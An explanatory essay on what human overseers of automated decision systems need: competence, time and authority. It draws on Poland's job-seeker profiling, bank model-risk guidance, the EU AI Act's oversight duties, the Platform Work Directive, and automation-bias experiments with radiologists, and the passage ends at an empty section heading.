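# Competence, time and authority for people who oversee automated decisions

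## What does a human overseer need in order to disagree with a machine?

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning a person to watch a system that scores, sorts or decides, so that they can step in when it goes wrong. Banks use such systems to score borrowers, employers to rank applicants, hospitals to read scans and welfare offices to sort claimants. Lawmakers often treat this person as a safeguard, and the EU's AI Act requires human oversight for the uses it lists as high-risk.

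An *overseer* is anyone whose job is to watch an automated system and intervene when needed. A *reviewer* is an overseer who checks individual outputs, such as a loan officer who checks each applicant's credit score. An *override* is a reviewer's decision to replace or set aside one output. *Suspension* means taking the whole system out of use for a time. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It is the usual explanation for why reviewers go along with a machine that is wrong, but some of the best-documented failures of oversight had at least as much to do with the reviewer's workplace as with the reviewer's thinking.

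### Profiling job seekers in Poland

Between 2014 and 2019, public employment offices across Poland used a 24-question questionnaire to sort every unemployed person who registered with them into one of three "profiles". Software filled in eight answers, such as age, sex and education, from existing records, and a counsellor entered the other sixteen after an interview. Each answer scored 0 to 8 points, and a higher total meant a poorer outlook for finding work. More than 22 points put a person in the second profile and more than 59 in the third, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska show in *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* (2020).

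The profile determined what help a job seeker could get. People in the second profile could apply for the widest range, including training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People in the third could get almost none of it, because the law steered them towards special programmes that local offices rarely ran. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska estimate that this affected 300,000 to 400,000 people a year. Job seekers had no right to appeal against a profile, and the closest thing to a remedy was the counsellor's power to change it by hand.

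Counsellors hardly ever changed the profile the tool assigned. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2018) cites a 2015 ministry report that found staff did so in 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. A later figure from the same researchers is less precise, at below 4%. Yet 49.3% of counsellors had used the option at least once. So about half the staff knew how to override the tool and had met at least one case that seemed to call for it, but they still accepted nearly every profile.

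Working conditions explain much of this. A counsellor who changed a profile had to type a justification, which took time, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded all such changes, so the ministry could check them later. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. The average profiling interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most interviews took four minutes or less. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that counsellors also lacked training and clear guidelines on when to override. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

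A low override rate does not by itself prove that oversight failed. If the tool had sorted nearly everyone correctly, 0.58% might have been about right. But that is hard to accept given how staff viewed and used the tool. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) reports that 44% of job-centre staff in an official evaluation called it useless in their everyday work. Counsellors also exercised judgement without using the override. For instance, the questionnaire's list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so one counsellor ticked "too much competition" for a homeless client whose main problem was the lack of an address. Another approach was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in the third profile whatever the score.

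In a later study, *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) describe a general pattern in which staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to overrule it, and tended to work around it without openly correcting it. This is arguably worse than obedience or open disagreement. A counsellor who quietly alters the answers changes the outcome without recording any disagreement, so nobody can check the counsellor's judgement or learn that the tool needs fixing.

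Automation bias may well have played a part too. According to GISWatch, many staff treated the computer as the ultimate decision-maker, while others treated the profile as one part of a wider assessment. But Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that research on oversight has focused on the limits of human cognition and neglected the setting, and traces the Polish counsellors' behaviour to policy, organisational, professional and technological factors. If that is right, telling counsellors to think harder about the score would have changed little. The decisions that ended the tool's use were made outside the offices. The Constitutional Court ruled against the legislation behind it in 2018, and the government stopped using the tool a year later.

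### Four conditions for effective oversight

The most careful general account of what an overseer needs is *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), by Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, who include computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and a psychologist. They take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person can reliably do that if and only if four conditions are met.

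1. *Causal power.* The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. For a factory robot that may mean a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, the ability to disregard a ranking may be enough.
2. *Epistemic access.* The overseer knows enough about the situation: what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Perfect knowledge is not necessary.
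3. *Self-control.* The overseer can decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy this, and so can a job so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention.
4. *Fitting intentions.* The overseer wants to reduce the risk, and gives other people's interests suitable weight in doing so.

Sterz and colleagues also treat the first three conditions as requirements for moral responsibility, so an organisation that withholds power, information or a workable job from its reviewers cannot fairly blame them for the errors they miss.

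Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off the list. They regard it as something that makes the four conditions easier to meet, since a competent person is more likely to understand the case and use the available powers well. This works for the philosophical definition, but it obscures the largest expense for someone staffing an office, which is obtaining expertise and training.

The EDPS also changes the third condition, replacing the self-control described by Sterz and colleagues with "agency", meaning that the operator must be able to override the system when appropriate. It adds that operators have agency only if they do not fear consequences from their employer for overriding it. Rest can help a reviewer whose self-control is weakened by tiredness, but a reviewer who fears the employer needs protection from those consequences.

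The Polish counsellors met some of these conditions better than others. Sterz and colleagues distinguish options that are real but unattractive from "pseudo-options", which only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. The Polish override worked, so in most offices it was a real but unattractive option, and counsellors lacked causal power only where a manager had banned it. At 20 seconds a question, they clearly had little epistemic access. Their intentions were also under strain, because offices with better results received extra money that they could hand out as staff bonuses, which gave counsellors a reason to favour the clients most likely to find work.

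Having to type a justification can make an overseer more careful. But Sterz and colleagues hypothesize that people who must file a report after each override, and who doubt they could defend the decision, may not override at all. The Polish figures are consistent with this but don't prove it, since heavy caseloads and nervous managers also discouraged overrides.

### What bank supervisors ask for

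American bank supervisors arrived at a similar list while dealing with a practical problem. Banks use statistical models to price loans and estimate losses, and a flawed model can lose a bank a great deal of money before anyone notices. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, with "effective challenge" as its guiding principle, meaning criticism of a model by informed people who can get it changed. Under the guidance, effective challenge depended on incentives, competence and influence.

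The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced that letter on April 17, 2026. The Federal Reserve issued it jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The new guidance keeps the idea but changes the requirements to enough expertise to criticise the model, enough independence to stay objective, and the organisational standing and influence to bring about change. The two lists correspond roughly as follows.

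| What the person needs | Sterz and colleagues | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to change something | Causal power | Influence | Standing and influence |
| Knowledge | Epistemic access | Competence | Expertise |
| A sound motive | Fitting intentions | Incentives | Independence |
| Attention and freedom to act | Self-control | No direct counterpart | No direct counterpart |

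The match is loose, partly because the jobs differ. A bank's challenger examines a model over weeks and asks for it to be rebuilt or restricted, while a reviewer has one case on the screen and a queue behind it. This difference probably explains the gap in the last row, as fatigue matters less to someone writing a validation report. Replacing incentives with independence also changes the meaning, because a challenger can be fully independent of the team that built the model and still gain nothing by finding fault with it.

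The bankers' most useful addition is standing, the rank to make others act on a pattern of errors. An overseer can have a working override button and still lack it. A Polish counsellor could correct one client's profile, but getting the ministry to add homelessness to the questionnaire was harder.

SR 26-2 has limits as a template for other fields. It is not enforceable. The agencies state that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI (systems that produce text or other content) and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks on their own) because they consider both to be new and changing fast. The guidance therefore covers a conventional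 credit-scoring model but not a language model that drafts the reasons for refusing a loan. The agencies leave banks to work out suitable controls for the language model through their general risk management.

### When overriding does harm

Disagreement with the machine is good only if the reviewer is right often enough. Sterz and colleagues note that people with too little trust in a system, or too much confidence in themselves, also override accurate outputs. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) accordingly defines human intervention as the work of someone with both the competence and the authority to change an output. Authority alone is not enough, as a simple calculation shows.

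A reviewer can correct some of a system's errors and still increase the total by overriding correct outputs. Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 20 of the 50 errors (40%), leaving 30. If the reviewer also overrides 3% of the 950 correct outputs, they add 28.5 errors on average, which brings the total to 58.5. If they override only 1%, they add 9.5 and the total is 39.5.

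A difference of two percentage points decides the matter because correct outputs are so much more numerous than wrong ones. In general, let *N* be the number of cases, *e* the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects, and *f* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Then:

net errors removed = *N* × [*e* × *c* − (1 − *e*) × *f*]

Review reduces errors only if *c*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. With a 5% error rate, the right-hand side is 19, so the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The ratio is about 13 for the reviewer in the first example and 40 for the reviewer in the second, so only the second meets this condition.

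The more accurate the machine, the more accurate a reviewer must be to improve its results. If the more careful of these reviewers checks 1,000 outputs from a system that errs in 1% of cases, the reviewer will fix 4 of the 10 errors but spoil an average of 9.9 of the 990 correct outputs. The reviewer is as skilled as before, but now introduces more errors than they fix, although they were clearly helpful with the weaker system.

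In other words, reviewers help only if more than half of their overrides are right. In the harmful example, 20 of 48.5 overrides were right (41%), and in the helpful one, 20 of 29.5 were (68%). An organisation that can later establish the right answer for even a sample of overridden cases can therefore find out whether its reviewers are helping, but not how many errors they missed.

All of this counts every mistake as equally bad, which is seldom true. If each error left standing does *B* units of harm and each correct output spoiled does *L* units, the benefit of review becomes:

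*N* × [*e* × *c* × *B* − (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L*]

Suppose that wrongly excluding a job seeker from training does twice the harm of wrongly admitting one, and that all 50 of the machine's errors are wrongful exclusions. The reviewer who looked harmful above then prevents 40 units of harm and causes 28.5, so the review reduces harm overall. Whoever designs the review has to set those weights as a matter of policy, because accuracy figures can't determine them. The formula also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time and assumes that overriding a wrong output always produces the right one. A Polish counsellor choosing among three profiles could replace one wrong profile with another.

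Counsellors in Poland changed 0.58% of profiles, or 5.8 in every 1,000. If, for illustration, the tool had been wrong in 50 of every 1,000 cases, even flawless overrides would have fixed fewer than 12% of its errors. Careless overrides could not have done much damage either, so counsellors could barely affect the outcome, at least through the official channel.

### Authority on paper and authority in use

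Formal authority is what the rules or the software allow reviewers to do, while usable authority is what they can do on an ordinary working day without too much disadvantage to themselves. Some oversight bodies lack even formal authority. The EDPS recounts that when England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

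Cases where overseers have the power to intervene but don't use it are harder to spot, because the formal arrangements look sound. The EDPS gives the example of Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax data against welfare records from 2016 to 2019 to claim back supposed overpayments. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, and in the EDPS's view they had both the power and the understanding to stop incorrect ones. Many sent notices out without proper review because management had set targets for the number issued. Fear can have the same effect, because reviewers who wrongly override the system are held personally responsible, whereas responsibility for accepting a wrong output is shared.

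Poland's procedure built in this imbalance. Counsellors could accept the computer's profile without explanation, but had to explain any change in writing and were warned that the system kept a record. The ministry had a reasonable case for requiring reasons, since this may prevent careless overrides, which do harm. In the formula, it should lower *f*. But requiring reasons only for disagreement is likely to lower *c* as well, and the 0.58% figure cannot show which fell further. An office could keep the requirement without favouring acceptance by also asking counsellors to justify a random sample of the profiles they accept.

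## What does EU law require of the people who oversee AI?

The EU's AI Act will require organisations that use certain AI systems to give their overseers some of what the Polish counsellors lacked. The Act divides duties between the *provider*, the organisation that develops an AI system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model from a software firm, the firm, as provider, must make a system that people can oversee, and the bank, as deployer, must assign suitable people to oversee it.

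Both duties concern *high-risk* systems. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system high-risk, such as credit scoring, hiring and deciding who gets public benefits. Other systems are high-risk because they serve as safety components in regulated products such as medical devices. Adding a human reviewer doesn't stop a system from being high-risk. As the law firm Arthur Cox notes in its summary of the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not change what a system is for.

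The Polish tool might have fallen outside the Act. The recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles) exclude software that only carries out rules written by people, and a questionnaire with fixed points for each answer looks much like such software.

### What the provider must make possible

The European Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the provider's duties as they stood on 27 July 2026. The system must enable an overseer, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

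- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The provider can build the necessary measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring model might build in a warning that an applicant is unlike anyone in its training data. It might also instruct the deployer to have a loan officer read every refusal.

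The first three items correspond to what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and the last two to causal power. Article 14 does not cover tiredness, workload or motive, which the deployer mostly controls. The item on automation bias is also weak, because a provider could arguably satisfy it with a paragraph in the manual, and a reviewer who knows about the bias can still succumb to it.

### Whom the deployer must assign

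The deployer's main duty towards overseers is a single sentence in Article 26(2), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this requirement, and *Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised the draft for giving little emphasis to overseers' responsibilities. Legislators then added the requirement but did not define competence, training, authority or support.

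Under Recital 91, overseers' competence should include an adequate level of *AI literacy*, which the Act defines roughly as the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. This definition doesn't cover knowledge of the subject matter. A loan officer who understands statistical models but can't read a small firm's accounts will struggle to spot a wrong score. The Act requires no degree, licence or exam in AI or the subject matter, so the deployer has to work out what mix of knowledge the job needs.

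No article sets training hours, a syllabus, a test or a refresher course either, so a deployer could run a course that doesn't change how reviewers decide. The provider may be responsible for some of the training, because Article 9 lists training for deployers, "where appropriate", among the ways a provider can reduce a system's risks.

"Authority" in Article 26(2) could mean permission to change one output, permission to stop the system, or enough rank to get a faulty system repaired. It should at least include permission to change an output, since there is little point in a provider supplying an override that the deployer's staff are not allowed to use. Nothing in the provision clearly covers the rank needed to get a system repaired, which American bank supervisors call standing. It is also unclear whether formal authority is enough. If an employer permits overrides but marks staff down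 for making them, a regulator would have to argue that "necessary" authority means authority that people can use without being penalised. I expect that argument would succeed in a blatant case, but no court has had to decide it.

Support is the vaguest of the four terms and potentially the most useful. It could cover enough time for each case, a colleague to consult, software that shows the relevant facts, or a manager who backs a reasonable override. Recitals 73 and 91 both repeat the words competence, training and authority but omit support, so the Act does not explain the term.

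Counsellors in most of the Polish offices had authority to change a profile. An inspector applying Article 26(2) could have objected to the lack of training straight away, but to object to the rushed interviews or heavy caseloads, the inspector would have had to treat time as a form of "support" and then decide how much was necessary.

### Who would judge a breach

In most cases, a national *market surveillance authority*, the kind of body that checks product safety, would decide whether a deployer had complied. For banks, this is normally the financial supervisor. The Commission's AI Office supervises some systems built on general-purpose AI models, and systems inside very large online platforms. However, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act, lets the Office supervise a deployer only if the deployer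 is also the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own institutions.

A deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the penalty rules in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The percentage sets the limit once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million. For small and medium-sized firms, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extended that relief to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large for that category, so one with a turnover of €100 million could be fined at most €3 million. Each member state decides how far to fine public bodies, so a job centre might face no fine.

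These penalties fall on the organisation, not the overseer. A breach should be easy to prove if reviewers had no training or no permission to override the system, and much harder if the complaint is that they had too little time. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and logs that showed reviewers accepting outputs within seconds would be good evidence. But outside biometrics, the Act does not expressly require the logs to record what reviewers did.

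### Two people for each biometric match

Only Article 14(5) of the Act sets a minimum number of overseers. It covers *remote biometric identification*, in which a system identifies people from a distance, typically by comparing faces on camera with a database. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

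This is in effect a staffing rule, because a control room with one qualified person on the night shift can't act on a match until a second person has checked it. Recital 73 eases the burden a little by allowing the two people to come from different organisations and one of them to be the system's operator. The system's log can record both checks, and Article 12 requires the log to identify who made them.

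The value of a second check depends on how independent it is. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms a false match with probability *p* and wrongly rejects a true match with probability *r*. If their errors are independent, then:

chance that both confirm a false match = *p*²

chance that at least one rejects a true match = 1 − (1 − *r*)²

With *p* at 20% and *r* at 5%, adding a second reviewer cuts the share of false matches that are confirmed from 20% to 4%, but raises the share of true matches that are rejected from 5% to 9.75%. That trade is sensible where a false match could lead guards to detain an innocent person. But if the second reviewer copies the first, the share of false matches confirmed stays at 20%, and the deployer pays for a second review that adds nothing. The benefit therefore depends largely on the two reviewers verifying each match separately, as Article 14(5) requires.

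The two-person rule has an exception that covers many of the most likely users. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception must have a basis in law, so an agency can't grant it to itself. Even with the exception, Article 26(10) bars police who search recorded footage from taking a decision with adverse legal effects for someone based solely on the system's output, though it does not set how many people must be involved in the decision.

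### How AI literacy differs from overseer training

Article 4 contains a broader and weaker duty on *AI literacy*. It applies to providers and deployers of AI systems at every risk level and covers all staff who operate or use those systems. From 2 February 2025, organisations had to do their best to ensure that these staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development" of it, and the amended article states that they need not guarantee any individual a specific level.

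The EU's stated reason was that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms most. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that in practice a business now runs less risk if a particular employee knows too little.

For overseers of high-risk systems, Article 26(2) is stricter than Article 4 because it requires them to be competent. A company may satisfy Article 4 by offering a good course that some employees fail to absorb, but it cannot then assign one of those employees to oversee a hiring system. Recital 91 describes competence partly in terms of AI literacy, but this is a weak argument for applying Article 4's softer standard to overseers, since the new sentence about guarantees refers only to the obligation in Article 4.

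Until Article 26(2) starts to apply, though, Article 4 contains the Act's only general duty relating to an overseer's training. In 2026, the Act requires a lender to give a loan officer who reviews credit scores some support in learning about AI, but does not yet require it to ensure that the officer has the competence, authority or time to do the job.

### When the duties start

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028. The EU said it delayed the duties because the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

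If a system is already on the market or in use when the duties start, the Act applies to it only after a significant change to its design. A bank that introduces a scoring model in November 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore never have any duty to its reviewers under Article 26(2) for that model. Recital 39 of the amendment extends this to later copies of the same type and model, so a second bank could buy the unchanged product in 2029 and be exempt in the same way. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

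The amendment will also put AI safety components in machines under the EU's machinery rules. The Commission must add requirements to those rules that reflect several parts of the AI Act, including Article 14 but not Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled industrial robot will therefore have to make oversight possible, but these rules will not require the factory that uses it to assign a competent overseer. The factory will still have duties under workplace safety law.

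### Guidance and standards in preparation

Official guidance could define the four undefined terms. The 2026 amendment requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. Draft guidelines published in May 2026 cover which systems count as high-risk, but leave the duties of providers and deployers to later documents (European Commission, 2026). Such guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has written its own guide to Article 14.

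*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), published by the German standards institute DIN, is the English version of a draft European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3. Its table of contents lists clauses on overloaded overseers, the time available to react, tests for automation bias, and training material. For remote biometric identification, it also lists clauses on the competence of reviewers and on keeping them independent, which the two-person rule depends on. DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October.

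The standard will help deployers less than this list suggests. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* page describes it as primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Under Article 40, a system that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the Act's design requirements, including Article 14, but the presumption does not cover the deployer's duties under Article 26. A bank could buy a model that complies with every clause on overload and still give its reviewers too many cases.

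Outside the EU, Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, issued draft criteria in 2026 for the people who review automated decisions.

### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The EU has written a fuller rule for one industry. The Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) covers companies, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps, that use automated systems to organise people's work. Article 10(2) sets out what the people who oversee those systems must have.

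| | AI Act, Article 26(2) | Platform Work Directive, Article 10(2) |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Deployers of high-risk AI systems | Digital labour platforms |
| Competence, training and authority | Required | Required, expressly including authority to override |
| Resources | "Necessary support" | "Sufficient human resources" |
| Protection from dismissal and discipline | None | Required |
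| Start | December 2027 or August 2028 | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |

The protection covers dismissal "or its equivalent", disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment. The words "or its equivalent" matter because a platform may hire its overseers as contractors, whom it can drop without formally dismissing them. The AI Act's nearest counterpart is Article 87, which extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act. A reviewer who overrides a credit score is usually disagreeing about one applicant rather than reporting a breach, so Article 87 would rarely protect them.

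Other parts of Article 10 require platforms to act on serious problems that overseers find. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a violation of someone's rights, they must take steps to prevent a repeat, which can include changing the system or stopping its use. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account. Article 26(5) of the AI Act includes a duty to suspend a dangerous system, but the Act doesn't require regular evaluations of this kind.

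Most governments missed the deadline. On 1 December 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reported that three countries had adopted the required laws: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. About half of the other 24 were debating bills. Two days later, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) put the total at four. The fourth is apparently Lithuania, judging by the countries under which the Hungarian news site 444 filed *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026).

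Germany is among the latecomers. Eurofound (2026), an EU research agency, reported in late September that the government had not published a draft bill and that the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had asked for one. Spain and Belgium already had laws on platform work, but the ones the law firm Littler describes concern whether workers count as employees, not oversight.

A directive obliges governments to pass laws, and an individual generally can't enforce it directly against a private employer. An overseer at a delivery company in a country without such a law may therefore have no protection from dismissal, even though the EU's deadline has passed.

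### Should deployers be free to organise oversight themselves?

The AI Act's looser approach is partly deliberate. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures the provider has specified. A deployer could cite this against a regulator who demanded more reviewers, although the regulator could answer that the deployer must still provide support, however it chooses to organise it.

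There is a good case for this freedom. The Act covers a radiologist's software, a bank's credit model and a welfare office's sorting tool, and no single ratio of staff to cases would suit all of them. The deployer usually knows the work better than a legislator does. Detailed rules can also backfire, as Poland's demand for written justifications probably did. Review can add errors when a system is already very accurate, so a fixed quota of reviewers could make decisions worse.

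Employers need to be able to move reviewers whose overrides are mostly wrong, but the Directive protects overseers from dismissal "where they exercise their functions" without distinguishing good overrides from bad ones. National lawmakers or courts will have to decide whether persistent poor judgement is a legitimate reason for removal.

These arguments are much stronger for staffing than for protection. The right number of reviewers varies between workplaces, but in any workplace a reviewer who expects punishment for a reasonable override has a reason to stay quiet. Limiting protection to platform work is also hard to defend. A person who checks automated decisions about couriers for a delivery app is entitled to protection under the Directive, while someone who checks similar decisions about warehouse staff is not, because the warehouse is not a platform. According to Eurofound, Germany's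 labour ministry does not currently plan to extend the Directive's rules beyond platform work.

EU law already combines the two for data protection officers. Under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, an organisation must give its officer the necessary resources and may not dismiss or penalise the officer for doing the job, but it can still decide how to organise much of the work. Extending this to every reviewer would be a larger step, since a company typically has one such officer and may have hundreds of reviewers. The Commission could do part of this in its guidelines on Article 26 by treating adequate time and freedom from reprisal as part of "necessary support". Those guidelines will not be binding, so a dismissed reviewer would still need protection under national employment law.

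## Does expertise protect a reviewer from wrong AI advice?

Expertise only partly protects a reviewer from wrong AI advice. When researchers deliberately give professionals wrong advice, the experienced ones usually resist it better than beginners, but many still follow it. Experience also leads some of them to reject correct advice. A deployer that equates the AI Act's "necessary competence" with years in the profession would therefore miss part of what the job requires.

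### Three kinds of competence

*Field knowledge* is knowledge of the subject, such as what a tumour looks like on a mammogram. *System knowledge* is knowledge of how a particular tool fails, such as by mistaking a harmless irregularity in a blood vessel for an aneurysm. *Self-knowledge* is the ability to judge when one's own view is better than the tool's.

A person can have a lot of one kind of expertise and little of another. A radiologist with thirty years' practice may not know which scans a newly installed tool gets wrong. Most experiments record how long people have worked in their field, which is a rough measure of field knowledge and a very poor measure of the other two kinds of expertise.

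### Wrong advice on mammograms

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

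| Experience | Readers | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher, RSNA. When the AI's advice was right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a real difference only when the advice was wrong, and even then the very experienced readers misjudged more than half of the mammograms. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow advice that overstated how worrying a scan was.

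These figures don't transfer directly to a hospital. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points out that the system was simulated. Its 30% error rate is also high, and the top group had only five people. Radiologists read every mammogram with advice, so it's unknown how many of the 12 they would have got right alone. The comparison between groups is more informative than the size of any one drop.

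### Newer systems

Later experiments mostly find the same ordering, though the amount of protection varies a lot. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans from 20 patients with and without an AI that sometimes raised false alarms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the false-alarm cases as unremarkable without AI, but only 23% when they saw the false alarm. The rate fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced readers. Each figure is based on only 30 ratings, so the unchanged rate is weak evidence that very experienced readers are immune.

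Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on skin disease, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They gave AI advice to 153 primary care physicians, who had to name the disease in a photograph. Some of the physicians also received an explanation written by a language model. Wrong advice barely changed the physicians' accuracy, but it clearly lowered that of 623 lay people on an easier task. In its summary of the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, MIT IMES says that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians.

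That is too generous, because the physicians' first choice was right in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. The comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task is a better test. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they gave right answers only when the AI was right. But this measure has a similar flaw, because someone who doesn't know the disease will also be wrong whenever the AI is. The experiment supports the view that expertise helps, but it doesn't show that doctors are unaffected by wrong advice.

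Wrong advice also misled doctors in a trial described in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour AI course and could consult ChatGPT on fictitious cases. Those whose version contained planted errors did significantly worse. Both this trial and the skin experiment used OpenAI models that are now well out of date. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but doctors would not necessarily catch a larger share of the ones that remain.

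Experiments measure harm most clearly when they record experts' judgements before showing them any advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI. Wrong advice overturned initially correct judgements at a rate of about 7%. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%. More experienced participants relied less on the AI.

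### Why experience did not predict who gained from AI

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) seems to contradict this. The study analysed how 140 radiologists, with and without AI, judged chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists gave a probability from 0 to 100 for each of 15 possible findings, and the error was the distance between that probability and a reference value. AI helped some radiologists and made others worse. Neither years of experience, nor specialising in chest imaging, nor familiarity with AI tools predicted who would benefit.

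The contradiction mostly disappears when we separate the average benefit of AI advice from resistance to wrong advice. The average covers every case, and the advice was roughly right in most of them. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.68 points on average. When it was more than 80 points off, their error rose by 16.8 points. The harm from a terrible prediction was about 25 times the gain from a good one, but assessments with good predictions were about 475 times as common. Resisting every terrible prediction would therefore barely change a radiologist's average benefit.

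The mammogram experiment shows the same effect if we vary how often the system errs. Very experienced readers beat inexperienced ones by 2.6 percentage points when the advice was right and by 25.7 points when it was wrong. If *e* is the system's error rate, then:

overall gap = (1 − *e*) × 2.6 + *e* × 25.7

At the experiment's 30% error rate, the gap is 9.5 points. At 2% it is only 3.1, even though the experienced readers are just as much better at resisting bad advice. (This assumes that readers would treat a more reliable system in the same way, which they might not.)

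Beginners also have more room to improve. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI raised junior residents' accuracy from 75.8% to 78.9% and senior residents' from 76.1% to 80.4%. Consultants' accuracy rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. A beginner who accepts every suggestion from a good system will be more accurate on average but will repeat the system's mistakes. A hospital that chose its reviewers by how much they improved with AI could therefore choose the people who defer to it most.

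Yu and colleagues also found that radiologists who did badly without AI did not reliably gain more from it. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays will probably do better on the next attempt, with or without AI, so measuring skill and improvement on the same cases can make weak readers appear to benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues found a strong link between low skill and improvement when they measured both on the same cases, but it faded when they used separate cases.

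### Knowing how good one is

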